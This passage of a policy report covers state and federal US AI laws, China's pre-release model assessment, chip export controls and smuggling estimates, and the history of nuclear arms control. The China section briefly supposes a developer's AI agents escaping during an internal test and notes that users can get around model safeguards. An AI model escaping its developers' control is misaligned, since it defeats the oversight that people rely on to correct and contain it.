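Legal challenges can put pressure on an AI law even before a court rules, as they did in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act imposed a duty of care on companies whose systems make important decisions about people. xAI and the Justice Department challenged the law in court, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one based mainly on giving notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado's legislators had been arguing about the law since they passed it, so the lawsuits may have only added to existing pressure to change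 it.

A June 2026 draft bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In exchange, it would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and undergo independent audits every six months. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), auditors would have had full access to records, staff and systems, and each violation could have cost $1 million a day. At the panel Keith covered, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who has proposed a frontier safety law there, criticised the three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

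The November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act, her later bill with Obernolte, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. States could still pass stricter laws, which is much of what the industry wanted to prevent. Democrats also lack the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and Trump can veto what they pass. No federal statute overrides state AI law for now, so California's rules remain in force and New York's are about to take effect.

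### China's review before release

China regulated AI services earlier than the EU or California, mainly to control what content reaches the public. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) describes rules from 2021 that require recommendation algorithms to promote "mainstream values", and rules from 2022 that cover deepfakes and other synthetic content. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion.

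A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee sets out what the assessment involves. The company tests its own model on a large bank of questions, and at least 90% of a sample of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses everything. Officials tolerate some failures, which is realistic, because Reuel and colleagues note that no known method makes a model follow prescribed values every time and that users can get around the safeguards.

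China's registration requirement has affected release dates. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until the end of August, after officials approved it. Approval is not rare, though. By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 346 generative AI services.

These rules do little about frontier risks. The assessment mostly concerns political content, discrimination, privacy and other people's rights. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is guidance, not law. Rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026, and their draft focused on emotional dependence and protecting children and older people. The 2023 rules also exempt models not offered to the public, so a Chinese developer whose agents escaped during an internal test might have broken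 other Chinese laws, but not the 2023 rules.

The strongest evidence that a binding AI law can change what developers do comes from China. Regulators there check an AI service before its release, and a company that skips the check can't legally launch it. They could in principle use the same procedure to test for dangerous capabilities, if they had tests they trusted.

### A first step, or paperwork?

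Bommasani and colleagues argue that regulation should start with transparency. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and the industry has no settled norms for what to disclose. A regulator that can't yet say which safeguards work would probably write bad rules about them. If it first makes companies publish their methods and report failures, it can compare developers, learn which practices work and write better rules later. A transparency law is also relatively cheap for companies that already do most of what it requires, which makes it easier to pass. California's history supports that point, since SB 1047 failed and SB 53 became law.

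The report's principle is "trust but verify", though, and verification is largely missing so far. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups and researchers told EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute use and test results. Reuel and colleagues found in 2024 that no evaluation existed for many risks, and that officials had no way to verify whether someone was training a large model. Testing has improved since then, but a company can still satisfy a duty to evaluate its model with a test that would miss the danger. Under New York City's hiring law, few employers posted an audit and the regulator found almost no violations, which suggests that companies can ignore a law when nobody checks whether they comply.

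Disclosure duties may also do some harm. Reuel and colleagues warn that badly designed registration and disclosure rules can burden research and favour large companies, which can afford compliance staff. SB 53's revenue threshold partly addresses this concern, but it also leaves out small developers with dangerous models.

The results so far fit the sceptics' account better, but they don't show that transparency was the wrong place to start. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the Commission's powers for four months. The EU's version also has more potential than California's, because officials who learn something alarming from a report can order the developer to act on it. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its own published framework, but SB 53 doesn't let the state stop a release on the grounds that the framework is too weak.

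Whistleblowers could supply some of the missing verification at low cost. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and the AI Office has opened a secure channel for people who work with AI providers. An engineer may know that her company skipped a test or ignored its result, which an official could not learn from the published report. Her information is useful only if she trusts the protection enough to risk her job and the office that receives her report has someone free to investigate it.

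## Have chip export controls slowed China's AI?

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and there is more evidence about these controls than about any other attempt to steer AI. They have probably slowed Chinese developers by months rather than years. Chinese companies found ways around each rule, and US officials weakened the controls further.

US export controls can limit China's AI development because China can't make enough good AI chips itself. In 2024 Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, reportedly produced 200,000 of its Ascend 910B processors, while roughly a million Nvidia processors reached China legally, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Nvidia's most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, but US law still covers them. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US claims authority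 over goods made abroad with American designs, software or equipment, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains.

| Date | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking machines going to China | Nvidia designed chips that needed no licence |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, more countries, and Chinese-owned companies everywhere | Nvidia designed the H20; smuggling and rented compute grew |
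| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with licences for chips going anywhere in the world | The Trump administration never enforced it |
| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 | Washington reversed it in July; Beijing then restricted imports |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the more powerful H200 | BIS approved 879,000 chips, but few seem to have arrived |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies, and for five more countries | Too early to tell |

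### Chips built to fit the limits

The October 2022 rule defined an advanced chip by its processing speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated about as fast as the banned H100 but had slower connections to other chips, and legally sold it to Chinese customers for a year.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). It relied instead on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, and an H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. BIS also limited performance density, or TPP relative to the chip's size, because a buyer could otherwise combine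 many small chips into something equally powerful. A dense chip could need a licence with a TPP as low as 1,600, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023).

The same package covered dozens more countries, as well as any company whose headquarters or parent company is in China, wherever it operates. Nvidia responded with the H20, a much slower chip that stayed within the new limits. By April 2025 China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts as about 220,000 H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed.

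The controls achieved part of their aim, because Chinese buyers got slower chips for their money. But suppliers can design chips to fit under a published numerical limit, and Nvidia designed a new chip in less time than BIS took to revise a rule.

In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors, and to more of the machines that make chips. The following month the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May 2025, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. BIS objected that the rule burdened companies, stifled innovation and offended countries placed in its second tier, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance*. BIS gave exporters interim guidance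 and issued a replacement rule eighteen months later.

The administration's policy on the H20 changed just as quickly. In April 2025 it required a licence to export the chip to China, telling Nvidia that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported. It lifted the restriction in July, but by then Beijing had its own objections and restricted H20 imports.

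### How many chips did smugglers get into China?

Chip smuggling seems to have grown as the legal alternatives got worse. Allen's 2025 *Written Testimony* to a House committee found no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023, while Chinese companies could still legally buy the H800. Industry sources told Allen that large H100 smuggling operations were under way by early 2024. Some smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines.

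In April 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, made the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling. It put the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. Its estimate of physical chips is lower, at about 466,000, because many of the smuggled chips were newer and faster than an H100. News reports sometimes give the H100-equivalent range as a number of chips.

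Its researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, one based on diversions from legitimate supply chains and the other on sales in China, where most smuggled chips are sold. For the first, they added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered that figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the quantity each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000. The final estimate combines the two.

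Two cases make up almost 90% of the documented total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment through a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and courts have yet to test most of the allegations in Epoch's database.

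The detection rate is an even larger source of uncertainty. Epoch's central guess, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of diverted chips, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The same cases would imply eight times as much smuggling at a 10% detection rate as at 80%.

Other evidence suggests a large trade. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS 2025). Its earlier estimate for 2024 alone was 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch's similar result isn't independent, because Epoch borrowed part of its resale model from CNAS. Customs records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia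 recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### What those chips could train

For scale, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the California and New York laws, would need roughly 32,000 H100s to finish in 90 days. In practice, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, some 40% of its peak at the precision developers commonly use for training. One chip would therefore need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds to complete the run, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds.

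Epoch's lowest estimate of smuggled compute would be enough for nine such runs at once, its median for about 20, and its highest for about 50.

These comparisons exaggerate what any one developer could do with smuggled chips. A training run needs chips in the same data centre, or in a few closely connected ones, but smugglers spread them among many buyers. Listings in the CNAS search averaged 400 chips when sold as cards and 1,200 when sold in servers, so a buyer would need 27 to 80 average listings to collect 32,000. Developers also need chips for experiments and for running finished models. But some deals are larger. The equipment in the Supermicro case would have been enough for four of these runs if it had all gone to a single customer.

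Controls this leaky can't stop a determined Chinese company from training one very large model, but they can limit how many companies do it, how often they try again after a failure, and how much compute they have left to serve customers. The controls are therefore better suited to limiting the size of China's whole AI industry than to keeping a particular dangerous capability out of the country.

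### Approving the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. He argued that the sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). The H200 has about the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, far above the export limit set in 2023.

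The BIS rule that followed in January 2026 required officials to review applications for such licences case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The rule also capped exports to China at half the amount sold in the United States (Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*).

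In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published normally confidential chip licensing decisions. According to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), BIS approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that Chinese companies sought between December 2025 and May 2026. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have given China more compute than Epoch's median estimate of the total smuggled by the end of 2025.

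About 31% of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military links, but only Tencent was on it when BIS approved the sales, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. BIS refused most of Alibaba's request, approving 75,000 of about 950,000 chips.

Few of the chips seem to have reached China. None had arrived by May, and in July Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that shipments had begun but were very small (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026)). Nvidia then earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or about a tenth of the approvals. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, even licensed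 ones. The number of AMD chips that arrived is not public.

The Chinese government caused some of the delay by not allowing H200 sales until the middle of 2026. On paper, the US had lifted much of its restriction, and for several months China did more than the US to keep the chips out.

### Thirteen months without a new name

BIS can also put particular companies on its Entity List. US firms then need a licence to sell them controlled goods, and BIS usually refuses to grant one. Keeping the list current matters because smugglers can set up a new front company whenever BIS blocks an old one. BIS added 140 names in a single update in December 2024, but none from 9 October 2025 until 23 November 2026.

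Four former Commerce Department officials gave anonymous accounts of that period in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. One called the halt "a complete stop". The same official said enforcement officers had reported suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia that received Nvidia chips, but senior officials did nothing. The former officials also said Kessler insisted on approving even minor decisions, and that up to 50 skilled staff had left in 18 months, including the bureau's main expert on chips. Three of the bureau's senior posts were vacant. The department did not respond to CBS News. When Reuters asked about the halt in June, BIS said it used "many policy and enforcement tools" every day, including the Entity List, but didn't explain why it had published no additions (Republic World's *US Holds Off Blacklisting DeepSeek,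 CXMT And Over 100 Chinese Firms*).

The Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, confirms the gap, so the evidence doesn't rest only on former staff who left unhappily and may exaggerate. It is less clear who wanted the halt. Reuters reported that an interagency committee had approved more than 100 additions, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, and that the administration held them back to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. China controls the supply of rare earth minerals that American manufacturers need. If that report is right, the halt was the government's policy and BIS was following it.

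The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* summarises a different account, which Axios published in November. Axios's unnamed sources said Trump had authorised a crackdown on suspected smugglers three times in 2026 and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had repeatedly stalled it. If so, this was a principal-agent problem inside the cabinet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that other departments had supported action but "Commerce has the pen". But Bessent was defending himself in a scandal at the time, and Trump may well have wanted both a crackdown and a trade truce. Either way, exporters went over a year without any new names to check.

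Criminal prosecutions continued in the meantime, as the Supermicro case shows. Prosecutors can punish past shipments and deter other smugglers, but a case takes a long time to build. In the Supermicro case, BIS had put a hold on shipments to the front company well before prosecutors made the allegations public.

The controls also depend on how carefully exporters check their customers. After questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its top lawyer in December 2026, lawmakers from both parties criticised the company's compliance. Gregory Meeks said Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of compliance, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Lawmakers told reporters that Huang had acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken some of Nvidia's chips to China (The Straits Times' *US lawmakers say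 Nvidia’s top lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang*). Nvidia says it has a team that works to keep its chips away from bad actors, and it has created a board committee on export controls. Nvidia had cut off Megaspeed in June 2025, 17 months before BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

### Renting the chips instead

Chinese developers can train models on rented chips. As the rules tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the October 2023 rule barred exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China but didn't mention rented access. Given BIS's earlier advice on remote use, many companies reasonably thought the practice was legal. Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes rented computing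 power, so it understates how much Chinese developers can use.

BIS finally addressed rented compute in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, before the public could comment. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or about 20 other restricted countries. That equals the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years on 750 H100s, so the threshold is low enough to cover any serious frontier project.

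The rule also tries to stop exporters from deliberately staying ignorant of who uses their chips. Exporters must find out how a data centre checks its customers, and if it won't tell them, BIS will presume they knew about any Chinese use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Operators can't split a customer's capacity between connected sites to stay under the limit. The rule also covers chips already abroad if the data centre starts using them for restricted customers (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).

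The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies, and sets separate terms for the United Arab Emirates. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have required licences for all of these countries from May 2025.

Some gaps remain. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of many unconnected data centres. Those chips wouldn't help much with one giant training run, but they would be enough to run finished models or many small experiments. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. An operator that serves Chinese customers through a chain of resellers may also be hard to catch, because BIS has to detect the violation from overseas.

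The legal basis may not hold up in court either. BIS claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited much of this business, and it advises companies that read the rule more narrowly to report themselves. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had pushed Congress to pass the remote-access bill, and without Chevron deference a judge wouldn't have to accept the bureau's reading of the rule.

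Politics probably explains the rule's timing. BIS released it on 16 November, four days after Huang resigned from Nvidia over reports of affairs, including one with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies, and Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. A rule this long and technical takes more than four days to write, so the scandal more likely prompted the release of an existing draft than shaped its contents. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which suggests that other parts of the government had stopped waiting for Commerce to act.

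Data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule can't have had much effect before February 2027.

### How much compute does China have?

If the controls worked, China should have much less compute than its companies want and could afford, and this seems to be true. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips equals about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and a third of China's. This implies that China had about 9% of the world total, or some two million H100-equivalents. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped the same amount in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

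Chinese companies applied for 3.4 million chips in six months, more than the country's whole stock. They may have asked for more than they needed because they expected BIS to cut their requests, as it did with Alibaba's. But some buyers of smuggled chips have paid up to twice the manufacturer's price, which they would be unlikely to do if they could get enough compute elsewhere.

Chinese developers have complained about access to chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In late 2025, DeepSeek wrote in its V3.2 technical report that the model had less knowledge of the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. These statements are useful evidence, but a developer that is behind has a reason to blame its equipment, and none would admit to using smuggled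 chips.

China trails the United States by less in model capability than in compute. On Epoch's index of AI capabilities, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, and by four months at the narrowest. That average doesn't cover American models released in 2026. It also can't show whether export controls caused the lag, because American developers also started earlier and had more capital.

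Chinese developers can partly make up for scarce chips by learning from American models. Anthropic said in 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had run a campaign to extract Claude's capabilities to improve their own models. Chip controls do little to prevent this, because copying an existing model's abilities takes far less compute than developing them. Benchmark comparisons may therefore miss much of the controls' effect. A company short of chips can concentrate them on one impressive model but still be unable to serve as many customers or run as many experiments as an American rival.

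### Did the controls buy time?

Epoch estimates that the computing power of new AI chips sold worldwide doubles every nine months. If China's stock of compute would have grown at the same rate without the controls, halving it would put China about nine months behind, and reducing it by a quarter would put China less than four months behind. By the same method, smuggling shortened the delay by around five months, since China would have had about 1.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 without smuggled chips, instead of two million.

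Nobody knows how much the controls reduced China's compute, and a delay in compute isn't the same as a delay in capability. Still, the calculation suggests that the controls could have worked fairly well yet set China back by less than a year.

The best argument for the controls is that a delay of that length is valuable and that China has found no substitute for American chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, argued in December 2025 that Huawei's recent gains came from chips it had illegally obtained from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. He expected its next product to be worse, because Chinese factories would have to make it (The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wants the US to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make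 them. He makes a security argument, but he also has a commercial interest in the policy because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

Huang makes the best-known case against the controls, and he has an even clearer interest in the answer. He says they could give Huawei a protected home market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Chinese developers who can't rely on Nvidia have to write software for Huawei's chips instead. Their purchases pay for Huawei's next design, and their engineers find and fix faults in its chips. After several years, China might have a chip industry that American rules can't restrict, and the US would have lost both the revenue and the chokepoint.

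Beijing's behaviour supports part of this argument. It restricted the H20 after Washington had allowed its sale and delayed the H200, as a government would do if it had decided that depending on American chips was too dangerous. The American restrictions must have encouraged that decision. But the same behaviour undermines the case for selling more. If Beijing will turn away American chips to protect Huawei, selling them can't do much to keep China dependent, and China will buy them only until it no longer needs them.

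A protected market gives Huawei money and a reason to expand, but Huawei can produce only as many advanced chips as Chinese factories can make, and American controls on chipmaking machines and memory constrain those factories. Most of Washington's recent decisions have concerned finished chips. If the controls on machines hold, China will probably remain slow to replace foreign chips with its own, even with strong support from Beijing. If they are evaded as widely as the controls on chips, the US will have delayed China's AI by less than a year and helped create the competitor it feared.

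## How well have governments controlled nuclear weapons technology?

Governments have tried to control nuclear weapons since 1946, far longer than they have restricted AI chips. They first tried to keep the weapons out of national hands altogether, but this failed within a few years. They have done much better at stopping new countries from acquiring them. Limits on existing arsenals have been weaker, and the last one binding the United States and Russia expired in February 2026.

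### The failed plans of 1946

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its officials knew other countries would follow. Undersecretary of State Dean Acheson chaired a committee on international control. David Lilienthal led its board of consultants, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, according to the introduction to the U.S. Department of State's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946).

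The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need, according to Y-12 National Security Complex. The report rejected letting each country run its own nuclear plants under inspection. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended. Under the proposal, a country caught running a secret enrichment plant would have no innocent explanation. The authority would also do research, because a body that only policed others would know too little to recognise new threats, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

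President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). He had added penalties for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban and destroy the weapons and then work out the controls. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

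A large part of the problem was that the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own bomb project and let foreigners control its uranium while the Americans still had their weapons. The Soviets also expected to lose most votes at the UN, which made giving up their veto unattractive. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July.

Baruch's changes probably didn't decide the outcome, though. The original report also depended on Soviet cooperation, and Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. There was no shortage of ideas either. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for international control between July 1944 and June 1946.

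### Fifteen to twenty-five, or nine

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* says that in 1961, when the UN General Assembly called for a ban on spreading the weapons, most observers already expected the number of nuclear states to soar.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

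Policy can't explain the whole gap between the 25 nuclear-armed countries Kennedy warned of and the nine that exist today. He was describing what could happen if governments did nothing, and many countries that could have built a bomb never wanted one. But Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil all took steps towards a weapon and then stopped, so lack of interest can't explain the whole gap either.

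### How the controls work

The **Non-Proliferation Treaty** (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five promise to work towards disarmament and help the others obtain peaceful nuclear technology, as the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* explains. Argentina objected at the time that this was "the disarmament of the disarmed". India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

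Members without weapons must accept **IAEA safeguards**, the accounting and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The accounting works much like a warehouse stocktake. For each plant and period, inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors compare the operator's records with their own measurements and samples. They also install cameras and seals to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. The agency's benchmark is a "significant quantity" (8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium), which is roughly what a country needs for a first bomb.

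Measurement errors limit what inspectors can prove through accounting. A large plant that separates plutonium from used fuel may handle 8,000 kg a year. A 1% measurement error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore can't rely on the accounts at such a plant, and need cameras, seals and a nearly constant presence.

The IAEA can report suspected violations, but other parties have to prevent or punish them. **Supplier controls** are export controls on reactors, enrichment equipment and other goods that a weapons programme needs. Making fissile material is the hardest part of building a bomb, so these goods are a chokepoint.

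**Security guarantees** reduce the demand for weapons. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, and could threaten to withdraw that protection. It made this threat to South Korea in the mid-1970s after discovering that the country was planning a bomb, and pressed France not to sell Seoul a plant for separating plutonium. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and gave up the purchase soon afterwards. This was a success, but it is unclear how much of it was due to the treaty, the alliance or the pressure on the supplier.

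**Sanctions** are easy to underrate because they are imposed only after the threat of them has failed. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argued that states dependent on American trade or aid usually give in before the United States imposes any. The states that are sanctioned, such as North Korea, are those least likely to give in.

Military **force** has had mixed results. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Saddam Hussein responded by greatly expanding a secret weapons programme. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria didn't rebuild it.

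### Did the treaty itself matter?

In the treaty's first 50 years, only North Korea withdrew, and no country managed to build a weapon while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. But this record could be the same if the treaty had no effect, because the countries that joined may mostly have been ones that didn't want nuclear weapons. Such countries lose little by joining, while a government that wants a bomb can stay out, as India, Pakistan and Israel did.

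Earlier statistical studies didn't settle whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduces proliferation. Of 13 quantitative studies that Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed, six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*.

Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to address the selection problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). For each country in each year, their data records whether the country had ratified the NPT and whether it was pursuing nuclear weapons. They then estimated how inclined each state was to join treaties from its record of ratifying many other agreements. States that ratify similar sets of treaties get similar estimates. The technique comes from the study of legislatures, where researchers infer politicians'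 positions from their votes.

This allows a fairer comparison. For example, two countries might be equally willing to sign treaties and face similar threats, but join the NPT in different years, one in 1970 and the other in 1985. If the first was less likely to seek a bomb between those years, willingness to sign treaties can't explain the difference. After adjusting for this willingness, Fuhrmann and Lupu still found that NPT members were significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and the result held up in a range of tests.

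They suggest two reasons for the treaty's effect. Inspections reduce uncertainty about what other states are doing and make cheating harder and riskier. The treaty can also help in domestic politics, for instance by letting opponents of a bomb point out that building one would break an international commitment.

The adjustment is good but incomplete. A government that readily signs treaties on trade and human rights may have decided against a bomb for reasons those treaties don't reveal. Also, almost every country has joined the NPT, so researchers have few non-members to compare, and those few are unusual. The CSIS article on the statistics asks whether the question is "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that data of this kind could never separate the treaty's effect from countries' motives for joining.

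Even a treaty that only showed which states didn't intend to build nuclear weapons could have some effect, because a country that learns its neighbour doesn't want a bomb has less reason to want one itself. Kaplow (2015) argues that several such agreements together give governments useful information about one another's preferences. The treaty therefore probably reduced proliferation, but the evidence doesn't support a precise estimate of how much.

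### Evasion and repair

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the NPT, so the test didn't break the treaty, but exporters realised that they had no common conditions for such sales. They formed the **Nuclear Suppliers Group**, which published its first guidelines in 1978. Members agree which goods need control and require buyers to accept safeguards. But the rules depend on members' politics, and in 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India.

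Iraq was a more serious failure because it was an NPT member under inspection. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, including work at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited regularly. They had been checking the material and buildings Iraq declared, and had little power to look elsewhere. In 1997 the IAEA approved the **Additional Protocol**, which requires states to declare far more of their nuclear activities. It also lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take swabs that can reveal traces of undeclared uranium. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

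The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan found a way around the supplier controls. In the 1970s, while working in the Netherlands for a contractor to a European enrichment company, he took designs for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. Khan used the designs for Pakistan's bomb programme, then sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network of private traders and workshops. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship taking centrifuge parts to Libya. A factory in Malaysia, which was not in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had made the parts. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to outlaw such trade and control its exports. Many states have too few trained customs officers to do this well.

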